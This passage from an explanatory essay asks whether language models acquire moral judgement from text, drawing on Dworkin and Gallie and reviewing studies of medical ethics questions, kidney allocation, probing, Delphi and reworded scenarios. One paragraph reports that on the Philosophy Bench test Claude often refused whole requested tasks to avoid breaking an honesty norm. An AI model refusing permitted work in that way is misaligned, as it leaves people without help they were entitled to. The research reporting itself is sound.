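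The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a more domestic example in The New York Review of Books in 1972. A father tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought about. He also accepts that one of them might convince him that something he had thought fair was unfair. If so, he would say his instruction had covered it all along.

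In Dworkin's explanation, the father has appealed to the concept of fairness and left the children to develop their own conceptions of it. People share the concept if they agree on many standard cases of unfairness and use these to test more controversial ones. They have different conceptions if they disagree about why the standard cases are unfair, and therefore about the controversial ones. If the father had told his children to settle hard cases using Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have given them a conception.

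The American Constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual punishment", but hardly anyone questioned the death penalty when politicians adopted that clause. Dworkin argued that the penalty could still be cruel, because the politicians had appealed to the concept of cruelty, and later judges could obey them only by deciding for themselves what is cruel. A model trained on everything those politicians wrote would presumably answer that hanging is not cruel. It would be right about their conception of cruelty, but it would not have decided for itself what is cruel, as Dworkin thought a judge must.

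Dworkin thought that one conception of fairness is better than another, so the children must try to meet the standard their father has set and may fail. He therefore did not hold the ambitious claim. A review of his later book *Justice for Hedgehogs* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that he wanted philosophers to stop trying to define moral language and to look for interpretations of moral concepts that themselves draw on values. On this view, choosing between conceptions of fairness requires already valuing some things more than others, and a machine would have to get those priorities from somewhere.

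### What prediction does with a dispute

Suppose that 60 percent of the people who write about cases like Irene and Daniel's, in which two patients need the same kidney, would give it to the younger patient, and 40 percent would give it to the older one. If a model gives "younger" a probability of p, its average penalty is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p). This penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when p is 0.6. If the model gave the majority answer a probability of 0.99, its average penalty would be 1.85. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for reproducing the split.

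Ten times as much text with the same split would make the model's estimate of the 60 percent more accurate, but would not move it towards 100. If transplant surgeons favour the younger patient nine times in ten and campaigners for the elderly do so twice in ten, the model can also predict their judgements more accurately by working out which of them is writing. It would then have learned two conceptions of fairness, and would use whichever one the beginning of the passage suggested.

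Reward-based post-training can instead push a model towards one party's answer, although developers often limit how far it may move from the pretrained model. If 60 percent of human raters approve of the answer "younger" and the rest approve of the other answer, a model that always says "younger" gets approval 60 percent of the time. A model that gives the two answers in proportion to their popularity gets approval only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But the raters might prefer an answer that explains both sides, and the model would then learn to give that.

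A defender of text can object that this arithmetic leaves out the arguments people give for their verdicts. A model that could tell good arguments from bad might identify the 40 percent's case as the better one. But, as with the segregationist's pamphlet, training also rewards the model for predicting bad arguments. A model might learn to assess arguments because this helps it predict careful writers, but something would still have to make it apply those writers' standards when it answers a question itself.

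### How often doctors disagree

Soffer, Nesselroth and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, tried to measure the disagreement. They had three models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, write 1,248 multiple-choice questions on 52 topics from the American College of Physicians' ethics manual. Each model answered every question, and twelve practising physicians from various specialties and countries each answered a tenth of them.

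Physicians agreed with each other 55.9 percent of the time and with the models 57.9 percent of the time. The models agreed with each other on 76.8 percent of the questions that other models had written. The physicians rated the questions as only moderately complex, between two and three on a five-point scale. Many of them seem not to have felt torn, even when a colleague found the opposite answer fairly clear.

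The figure of 55.9 percent comes from questions that the researchers had told the models to make ambiguous, so it doesn't measure how often doctors disagree about medical ethics in general. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a question has no right answer, since doctors disagree about how to read X-rays too. Still, the examples involve familiar situations. For instance, all the models kept an adolescent's questions about sexual health confidential, while some physicians argued for exceptions if the patient or someone else was at risk.

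Soffer and colleagues consider two explanations for why models agree with one another more than doctors do. The models may apply established principles more consistently, in which case they could be useful consultants. Or the doctors' disagreement may reflect value pluralism, the idea that several conflicting values can be equally fundamental, in which case a model that always gives the same answer leaves something out.

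As with the AIs in Campolo's proposed test, these models may instead have agreed because they had read much of the same text. They also had similar post-training and were answering questions that similar systems had written.

The results also do not suggest that the models had simply learned what most doctors think. If doctors split 70 to 30 on a question with two answers, two doctors picked at random will agree 58 percent of the time, but a model that gives the majority answer will agree with 70 percent of doctors. The models in this experiment agreed with doctors only two percentage points more often than doctors agreed with one another. This is weak evidence, because twelve doctors are too few to represent the profession, but it is consistent with the models sharing a conception of medical ethics somewhat different from the doctors'.

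### One patient harmed for others

Models agree less when the cases set duties against results. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues gave 14 models five medical versions of the trolley problem, in which harming one person can save several. Some came from philosophers, and others, such as a decision about mass vaccination, were more realistic. The researchers put each dilemma to each model ten times and required a yes or no answer. They counted "yes" as utilitarian, or based on results, and "no" as deontological, or based on duty. GPT-4 and the Gemma models gave the utilitarian answer 20 percent of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview 44 percent, and Qwen 2 7B, a small Chinese model, 80 percent.

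A model could score 20 percent by always answering yes to one dilemma and always answering no to the other four. If the one was vaccination, its answers would be much like people's, since most people accept vaccines with rare fatal reactions but refuse to cut up one patient for his organs. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of which theory, if any, a model follows.

Some models also endorsed amputating a limb without consent. Sorin and colleagues say everyone would consider this unethical, and it would be odd to defend such an answer as one conception of harm among several. Other models repeatedly approved of giving a terminally ill patient enough morphine to kill him. The researchers ask whether this is euthanasia or falls under the doctrine of double effect, and say nobody has worked out what it would mean for a machine to intend one result and merely foresee another.

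### Choosing between two patients

The most detailed comparison with ordinary people is *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the same choices about who should get a kidney that hundreds of people had made in earlier experiments. They presented the work in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

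In one experiment, each patient was either 30 or 70 years old, drank either rarely or heavily, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. The 289 human participants generally cared more about age than about drinking, but might still choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and was in remission from cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Dickerson and colleagues compare this to alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. However, two of the other Gemini models ranked the eight patients exactly as people did, so learning to talk about patients does not inevitably lead a model to put one trait above all others.

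Gallie's game helps to explain why it is a mistake to fix on one trait. Even the supporters of the fast team, who talk as if only speed matters, must give some weight to direction, since nobody can bowl with speed alone. People with different conceptions of fairness usually also weigh more than one consideration. A doctor who favours the young would probably hesitate if the young patient was unlikely to survive the operation. A model that favours the young whatever their chance of survival has not quite learned that doctor's conception, although some people do hold principles this rigid and can defend them.

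When one patient was better in every respect, typically more than 90 percent of the human participants agreed with each other, and the models nearly always agreed with them. The models differed from people in cases where people disagreed among themselves. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. In a simpler experiment with 14 pairs of patients, 17 percent of the human choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of each model's choices.

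One might object that this compares many people with a single system that the researchers asked 60 times. A doctor who gave the same answer 60 times would seem reliable, and she would not be expected to represent the diversity of her profession. The researchers reply that hospitals and patients would consult one system repeatedly, so its answers should match the spread of human opinion. That is a reasonable worry about influence, since a million consultations with one opinionated doctor would be bad for public debate, but it does not show that the model judges any single case badly.

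The coin tosses are better evidence, because individual people chose them. The researchers repeated the experiment and let the decision-maker toss a coin between the two patients. People chose this fairly often across all the pairs, and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference to most models. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State report on the work, Hosseini suggests that people may choose the coin because they do not want to accept agency. If so, some people tossed the coin out of discomfort rather than because they judged the patients' claims to be equal.

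Finally, the researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 45 to 66 percent when the coin was available. The models also began to toss coins, but more than 60 percent of their tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had tossed.

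This may be partly a limit on what anyone could have learned, and not only a failure to learn when to be undecided. Given the same pair of patients, one person will toss a coin while another chooses. A model that isn't told which person it is predicting must get one of them wrong. The researchers also trained two simple programs with no language ability on the same decisions, and these scored 64 and 67 percent. The best language model did no better, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from differences between people.

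### Why similar reading leads to different verdicts

If models learned moral judgement entirely from text, one would expect models that had read similar text to judge alike, and to a considerable extent they do. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 dilemmas, mostly about 18 words long, and had five models answer each one yes or no three times. Pairs of models agreed 79 percent of the time. Because "no" was the more common answer, models answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 53 percent of the time. The researchers report a kappa of 0.55, meaning the models achieved 55 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

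The five models gave differing answers in 27 of the 59 cases that all of them answered. In 13 of these, only Llama 3 8B differed, a small model that answered no to nearly everything. The other four were unanimous in 45 cases and split in 14. They split more often over research ethics than over public health, though there were only nine or ten cases of each. The models split on nine of the 17 cases that the researchers rated "easy" and four of the eight rated "hard", so the ratings did not predict disagreement.

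Unanimous verdicts sometimes rested on different reasons. The researchers compared the models' reasons in seven cases where all five verdicts were no, and found that the main justification differed materially in two. The models' median self-reported confidence ranged from 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is rather high given how often their verdicts conflicted.

The five models differed in size, design, training text and post-training, and Mitsuyama and colleagues say that they cannot identify which of these caused the disagreements. Philosophy Bench, the test on which Claude refused and Grok complied, has the same weakness. Its dilemmas are requests for help, such as one from a doctor who wants to get round the protocol and enrol a child in a cancer trial. According to The Decoder, Claude differed from the other models most sharply over honesty, and often refused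 a whole task to avoid breaking a norm. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company is trying to produce, sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those of ordinary human ethics. Claude's strictness about honesty therefore probably comes from Anthropic's post-training rather than from web text that the other models also learned from.

Some runs of the benchmark also instructed the models to reason from duty or from consequences. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answers the most. This is what one would expect if pretraining gives a model several conceptions, and post-training and instructions mostly influence which one it uses. Across the models, instructions to reason from duty had a larger effect than those to reason from consequences, perhaps because developers had already trained the models to be cautious. OpenAI's GPT-5 models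 mostly avoided moral language and followed the user's preferences, which is one way to handle a contested concept, though it leaves the judgement to the user.

So post-training probably explains much of the disagreement between the leading models, and shared training text much of their agreement, but nobody can yet quantify either effect. If this is right, a chatbot's firm answer about a contested case may depend more on its developer's choices than on all the philosophy in its training text.

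### Knowing the argument

A defender of the text view can accept nearly all of this but reply that critics have misdescribed what there is to learn. On this reply, someone is competent with a contested concept like fairness if she knows the conceptions that people seriously hold, understands the reasons for each, and can tell when to withhold a verdict. Memorising a list of correct verdicts would not make her competent. Gallie's fifth condition supports this reply, since it requires people who use such a concept to have some appreciation of their opponents' criteria. A member of a transplant committee who could not see why anybody would count years of life gained would be a poor judge of fairness, even if the committee usually voted her way.

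In *When I say essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) applies Gallie's idea to medical teachers, who argue about "professionalism" with evidence and passion but rarely agree. On this account, their disagreement is part of the concept, and better data would not remove it. A student who learned one official definition of professionalism would therefore know less about it than a student who had heard the teachers argue about it.

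Text is a good source for the conceptions themselves, and probably a better one than experience, since utilitarians, libertarians and Confucians have all published their views but few doctors will work with all three. Gemini switches easily between duties and consequences, which suggests that a model can learn at least the outlines. Reasoning within a tradition would be a more demanding test. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)*, a newsletter article, describes a test of this kind by Chiu and colleagues called MoReBench-Theory, which has 150 dilemmas covering five ethical theories. The same team found almost no correlation between models' moral reasoning and their scores on general tests of reasoning and coding, so a model that is excellent at mathematics may not be especially good at working out what a Kantian should say.

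Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, note that few tests measure whether a model can reason from a principle to a verdict. Such tests matter because a model might recite a conception without being able to use it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered questions about their general moral values and then judged particular cases. The models' general values accounted for between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in their judgements, compared with 17 to 38 percent for people. Both models date from 2023, and the human figures are not high either. Still, a person who said she valued loyalty above all and then judged cases as if it did not matter would not really hold the conception she described.

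It is less clear that text can teach a model when to withhold a verdict. Writers often signal that a question is open, with phrases such as "reasonable people disagree", and a pretrained model that assigns two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent already has a rough measure of how divided people are. But people may be evenly divided because the considerations are finely balanced, because half of them have the facts wrong, or because half of them stand to gain from one answer. Only the first is a good reason for a judge to remain undecided, and a model would have to understand the argument to tell which applied.

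Judges also cannot always remain undecided. Gallie observed that life often forces people to take sides. A hospital with a donated kidney, for example, has to give it to somebody that day. Even a hospital that tosses a coin takes a side, because it treats the patients' claims as equal, which a patient with six months to live may dispute. A chatbot can instead lay out the considerations and leave the decision to the hospital. But it would be useless as an adviser if it did so every time, including when a surgeon asked whether he might amputate without consent.

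To avoid that, a model has to work out which conceptions of fairness deserve consideration. It can't safely judge this by how many people have written in favour of each, since a great many once defended slavery as fair. Text also contains the arguments that discredited slavery, and a model could learn from them that its defenders lost the argument. This would be harder with an ongoing dispute, such as whether a patient's drinking should count against him when he needs a kidney. People who disagree about that also disagree about whether the other side's view is a legitimate conception of fairness or merely a prejudice.

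## What models have picked up from text

It is easier to test whether a model has learned people's moral verdicts from text than whether it understands them. The cleanest tests use models that have only been pretrained, because nobody has yet rated or corrected their answers.

### A line from "do" to "don't"

BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned by filling in words that its developers had removed from ordinary text. It turns a phrase into a vector, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski and colleagues reported that a single line through this space runs from things people should do to things they should not. They called this line a "moral direction" and used a phrase's position along it as a moral score. If "help my neighbour" falls near one end and "rob my neighbour" near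 the other, the position of "lie to my neighbour" predicts what people would think of it.

This partly answers the worry that a learner from text would confuse opposites. But the title's word "biases" is fair, since the line reflects the norms of the people who wrote the text, whether or not those norms are good. A single score also cannot record that a life-saving amputation is bad for the patient in one respect and good for her in another, though it could rank the operation somewhere in the middle.

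### Looking for answers that fit together

Pretrained models do not reliably answer direct questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, got round this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which other researchers had introduced in 2025. Its premise is that correct answers to a large number of questions should help to predict one another. The model receives claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and the algorithm has to label each one true or false without seeing any human labels:

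1. The software labels a few claims at random.
2. It picks another claim, shows the model the ones it has labelled so far, and proposes a label for the new one.
3. If two labels contradict each other, for example by making A more pleasant than B and B more pleasant than A, it tries the consistent alternatives.
4. It scores the whole set. The score rises if the model could have predicted each label from all the others, and falls if contradictions remain.
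5. If the change improved the score, the software keeps it. If not, the software usually undoes it, but occasionally keeps it anyway, so that the search does not get stuck on a poor set of labels that no single change would improve.
6. It repeats this many times, going back to earlier labels as well as adding new ones.

The main part of the score is the sum of ln p over all the claims, where p is the probability that the model assigns to a claim's label, given the other claims and their labels. If there are four claims and p is 0.9 for each, the sum is −0.42. If the software then gives one claim the wrong label, p for that claim might drop to 0.1. The wrong label also makes the other three labels harder to predict, so p for each of those might drop to 0.6. The sum would fall to −3.8, and the software would probably change the label back.

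Alizadeh and colleagues tried this on four pretrained models, using samples from two collections of human verdicts. On 2,024 claims from one of them, Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, the algorithm's labels matched the human ones at least 81 percent of the time with every model. When asked directly, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing, and the much larger 70B version scored about 75 percent. The post-trained chatbot versions of Llama scored roughly eight points higher than the pretrained ones, but the algorithm was still more accurate. It also did about as well as models the researchers had fine-tuned on human labels.

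The other collection, ETHICS, has separate parts for different kinds of moral judgement:

| Part of ETHICS | Pretrained model | Asked directly | Most coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duty and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
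| Utilitarian comparisons | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

Here models fine-tuned on human labels still did better, although fine-tuning the models on their own coherent labels closed the gap on most parts.

The paper attributes the low scores on utilitarian comparisons to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but its sample question asks which of two afternoons spent with a younger brother was more pleasant. In one he giggles throughout a game of hide and seek, and in the other the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. The low scores are roughly what one would expect if models learn from text whether something is good or bad better than they learn how good or bad it feels. The comparisons may also be closer calls than the other questions.

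These results are good evidence that pretraining leaves a model with more information about moral verdicts than its direct answers reveal. They are weaker evidence of judgement, because ETHICS had been public for years before developers trained these models. Some of its longer cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The pretraining data may have included these cases along with the replies, and the algorithm would extract memorized answers as readily as reasoned ones. ETHICS also excludes cases on which its annotators disagreed, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model judges contested cases.

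Coherent answers can still be wrong. A segregationist's opinions also support one another, and pretraining text includes plenty of segregationist writing. The algorithm probably converged on answers close to the opinions of present-day crowdworkers because those opinions are common in the training text. Alizadeh and colleagues say that the algorithm works only when pretraining has already made the relevant concept salient to the model.

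### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for moral information inside a model without asking it anything. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on the model's internal activity. To build one for care, they might:

1. collect sentences that raise a concern about care, and pair each with a neutral sentence of similar length and subject;
2. run every sentence through the model and record its activity at one stage of the calculation as a list of numbers, h;
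3. find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that make w·h + b positive for the moral sentences and negative for the neutral ones;
4. test the same weights on sentences that the probe has not seen.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a probe on pretrained OLMo models for each of the six moral foundations, such as care and fairness. Every probe scored 100 percent at some stage of the calculation, but each test had only 16 sentences, so a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 percent.

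The results from different stages of the model's training are more convincing. Its developers had saved copies during training, so Reblitz-Richardson could probe the same model at each stage. Before training, the probes averaged 51 percent, about the same as guessing. They averaged 73 percent after 1,000 training steps and 97 percent after 5,000. The information can't have come from the probes themselves, because they would then have scored well on the untrained model too.

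Even so, a single general detector of moral language could pass all six tests, since each probe only had to distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson therefore compared the directions of the six sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The six moral directions averaged about 0.26, so they were mostly separate but had something in common. Six non-moral probes for features such as tense and grammaticality averaged 0.013. The overlap between the moral directions could reflect morality or the emotional charge that most moral sentences carry, and the study did not include the comparison that would settle which.

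*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used another method to find similar directions in seven larger pretrained models. For each of five foundations (all six except liberty), the researchers averaged the model's activity over scenarios about that foundation and subtracted its average activity over other scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In every model, posts about each foundation scored higher along its direction than comparison posts did, but some differences were small. The study's minimum standard was for a post about the foundation to outscore a comparison post more than 55 percent of the time, where chance would be 50 percent.

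The researchers repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of the same models. Post-training had strengthened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B, but the directions already existed before post-training. This is the clearest evidence that models form moral categories during pretraining.

However, detecting that a text concerns a moral category is different from judging the act it describes. A probe for care might respond to "the surgeon cut off his leg" whether or not the operation was justified, because both cases involve bodily harm. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, a probe also shows only where information is available, and the model may not use that information when it writes an answer.

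*Tracing Moral Foundations* used steering to test whether the directions could affect a model's answers. It added a multiple of one direction to the model's internal activity while the model answered a questionnaire about its values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved roughly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction moved them the other way. So the directions can influence the values a model expresses, but showing that they improve its judgement of cases would take a different experiment. A model that rates loyalty more highly after steering may be no better at deciding whether a nurse should report a friend who steals morphine.

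Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas to study how a model represents conflicts between moral foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. If the model represented this dilemma as care plus authority, the dilemma's direction would lie entirely within the plane defined by the directions for care and authority. On average, only about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction lay within the plane of its two foundations, compared with about 4 percent for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the rest represents the tension between two moral claims. It might equally represent features of storytelling, since the dilemmas were short narratives and the sentences for the original probes were plain statements.

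### Why an earlier study found no moral clusters

Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Morality is Non-Binary*. They trained a BERT-based sentence model on about 35,000 tweets, mostly about politics and protest, which annotators had labelled with moral categories such as care, harm, fairness and cheating.

One version, trained without the moral labels, learned to place two slightly altered copies of the same tweet close together and random other tweets further away. A second version learned to place tweets with the same moral labels close together. When the researchers plotted the results, only the second version had visible clusters for the different categories. They concluded that human labels are necessary and that training on text alone does not capture several dimensions of morality.

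The clusters in the second version are unsurprising, because the researchers had trained it to produce them. The first version's failure to form clusters is more informative, but a model can represent a category without grouping texts by it. For example, it may arrange tweets mainly by topic, with every tweet about a hurricane in one place, while still encoding which of them appeal to fairness.

Reblitz-Richardson found this combination in a much larger pretrained model. Probes could detect all six moral foundations, but when the researcher grouped the model's activity without labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. The best result was 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The two studies are therefore compatible. Pretraining teaches a model the moral categories but does little to make it organise everything around them, and people may still have to tell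 it which differences matter to them.

### Delphi and its critics

Delphi's developers went further by training it directly on moral judgements. They released it as a public demonstration in 2021, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes it more fully. They started with a version of T5, Google's pretrained language model, that had 11 billion parameters and that other researchers had trained on common-sense questions. They then trained it on Norm Bank, which they had compiled from four existing collections of moral judgements, including part of ETHICS.

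The figure of 1.7 million judgements overstates how many times a person considered a case, because the developers automatically reversed statements such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" to make false ones, turned some descriptions into questions and varied the wording. Most of the annotators whose demographics they could trace were educated, white Americans.

Delphi matched the annotators' verdicts on 92.8 percent of the Norm Bank cases it had not seen, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4, which was given no examples. Delphi could also take some added details into account. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save a child was okay, and that killing one to please a child was wrong. Jiang and colleagues concluded that ordinary language models have a limited moral sense and that developers need to teach it explicitly.

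Two results suggest that earlier training on text contributed more than this implies. Delphi reached 86.9 percent accuracy after training on 0.1 percent of the examples, fewer than 2,000. This may be because Norm Bank is repetitive, or because the model already had most of the necessary information and mainly needed to learn what sort of answer its developers wanted. The coherence algorithm later matched at least 81 percent of a sample of Norm Bank's labels without using any of them. That test used different questions, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that asking a model directly can underestimate what it has learned.

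Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make, on queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". It called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive. To test for prejudice, the researchers combined 213 groups of people with 38 human rights in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall and about 6 percent of those involving groups defined by wealth or class.

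The researchers counted every rejection as bias, which seems too harsh. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the original errors may therefore have been descriptions of the world as it is. North Koreans, for example, have a human right to leave their country, but in practice most cannot.

Zeerak Talat and co-authors published the best-known critique in 2022, in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They objected that Delphi's training data describe what some people think, whereas an answer such as "it's wrong" prescribes what the user should think. They also objected that using a single label per case hides disagreement among the annotators and treats their prevailing opinion as the correct answer. They were also concerned about accountability, because Delphi gave verdicts of a few words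 and could not defend them, whereas a person who condemns somebody's behaviour can be asked to explain why and may have to back down.

Jiang and colleagues respond to objections of this kind in their 2025 paper. They say that they release Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgements without endorsing them, and that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how anyone should behave. They defend learning from examples by arguing that researchers who wrote general rules would have to rely much more on their own values. They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people in different societies agree about much of morality.

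Delphi's developers cite John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that the principles behind people's moral judgements could be found by studying their verdicts on many cases. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct the verdicts. The developers tried a version of this by adding ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill", and a program that looked for the most consistent combination of the rules and Delphi's own judgements. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on a set of difficult queries and fell by 2 points on Norm Bank. They also retrained Delphi on corrected answers to queries from the public demonstration, which reduced the share of statements about human rights that it rejected from 1.3 to 0.7 percent.

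These are reasonable replies to the charge that Delphi simply repeats common prejudices. They do less to address the loss of disagreement, because the system still had to reduce each case to one verdict. Rawls's work also supports Delphi less than it seems to, because his 1951 proposal called for the considered judgements of competent people who knew the relevant facts and had thought about the interests at stake. Crowdworkers who judge a one-line description for a small payment may not meet that standard, however many of them there are.

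### Agreement with the average person

Researchers have also measured what models have learned by comparing their ratings with people's. In 2023, Dillion and co-authors asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 scenarios from published psychology experiments on a scale from unethical to ethical. They reported a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. Other researchers have cited this result widely, but it was not a test of text alone, because GPT-3.5 had been through post-training.

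A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. For human ratings x and model ratings y, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no such tendency and −1 if they lie on a falling one. It ignores any constant difference, so a model that rated every scenario exactly one point more harshly than people did would still have a correlation of 1.

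A high correlation may also conceal mistakes about the harder comparisons. Imagine four scenarios rated from −4 to 4:

| Scenario | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a patient for her money | −4 | −3 |
| Stealing from a sleeping patient | −3 | −4 |
| Visiting a lonely patient | 3 | 4 |
| Donating a kidney to a stranger | 4 | 3 |

The model rates theft as worse than murder and visiting someone as better than donating a kidney, yet its ratings have a correlation of 0.96 with human ratings because it separates the bad acts from the good ones. Dillion's 464 scenarios may have been subtler than these. But if a set of scenarios ranges from atrocities to kindnesses, a model can reach a correlation of 0.95 and still make quite serious errors about cases of similar gravity.

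Comparing a model's ratings with an average also hides disagreement among participants. If half of them rate euthanasia at 4 and half at −4, the average is 0, and a model that rates it 0 matches the average perfectly even though no participant gave that rating.

### Ethicists and moral Turing tests

Later experiments tested explanations and advice, which carry more information than a number. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the Ethicist column in *The New York Times*. They gave the model dilemmas from the column and asked ordinary Americans to rate both sets of advice. On average, participants found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study set out to measure perceived expertise. Readers may prefer advice that is sympathetic and well organised, and most are no better able than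 the person who wrote to the column to tell which adviser is right.

In a Turing test, people try to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Philosophers proposed a moral version in 2000, and Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran one in 2024. They showed 299 American adults pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4. Participants did not know that a computer had written any of the passages, and they rated GPT-4's explanations as better on nearly every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

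The researchers then told participants that one passage in each pair came from a computer and asked them which one. Participants did better than chance, so GPT-4 failed the Turing test in the usual sense. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's passages because they were too well written. This shows that being indistinguishable from people is a poor standard for moral judgement, since a model might fail the test despite judging well or pass it despite being prejudiced.

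The facsimile problem, that a model may only be recalling a correct answer, affects all these comparisons. Psychologists often print their scenarios in an appendix and put the average ratings in a table or an online file. If GPT-3.5's training data included these, its predictions of the ratings in the study by Dillion and her co-authors may have been partly recall. The Ethicist's readers and rival columnists have also discussed his dilemmas online, which may have helped GPT-4o even though it wrote its own advice.

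A model can give the usual verdict on a scenario without having stored that exact scenario. Somebody who has read fifty discussions of a surgeon killing one patient to save five can give the usual verdict on the fifty-first without considering the patients. This is often a sensible way to answer a familiar question, but a correlation with human ratings cannot distinguish it from judgement, because both produce the same ratings on familiar scenarios. If the experimenter changes a few words so that the act becomes right instead of wrong, a model that relies on the familiar version will give the wrong rating.

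## Whether verdicts follow a change in the case

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 of the scenarios on which GPT-3.5 had closely matched people's average ratings. They changed the meaning of each scenario but kept almost all of its words. In one, somebody cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Changing this to "to shave him" makes the act a favour rather than an assault.

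The researchers randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the originals or the new versions on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). They gave four models the same task ten times each, adding some example ratings and a warning that surprising words were not errors. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, which other researchers had made by training the Llama model on about ten million human answers from 160 psychology experiments.

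All four models agreed almost perfectly with people about the originals. People then rated many of the new versions quite differently, while GPT-4o-mini mostly repeated itself:

| Original and new version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win / running in it to win | −2.5 / 1.2 | −3.8 / −3.9 |
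| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | −2.4 / 1.2 | −3.5 / −3.3 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.8 / 1.2 | −4.0 / −1.6 |

GPT-4o-mini thought that running in a marathon in order to win was slightly worse than cheating in one. It did notice the rats, but still disapproved of the traps. The results for all 30 scenarios were as follows:

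| | Correlation between ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating | Correlation with people on the new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.61 |

A reader who noticed none of the changes and repeated people's ratings of the original versions would score 0.54 in the last column, because people's ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.54. GPT-4o-mini did no better than this, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse.

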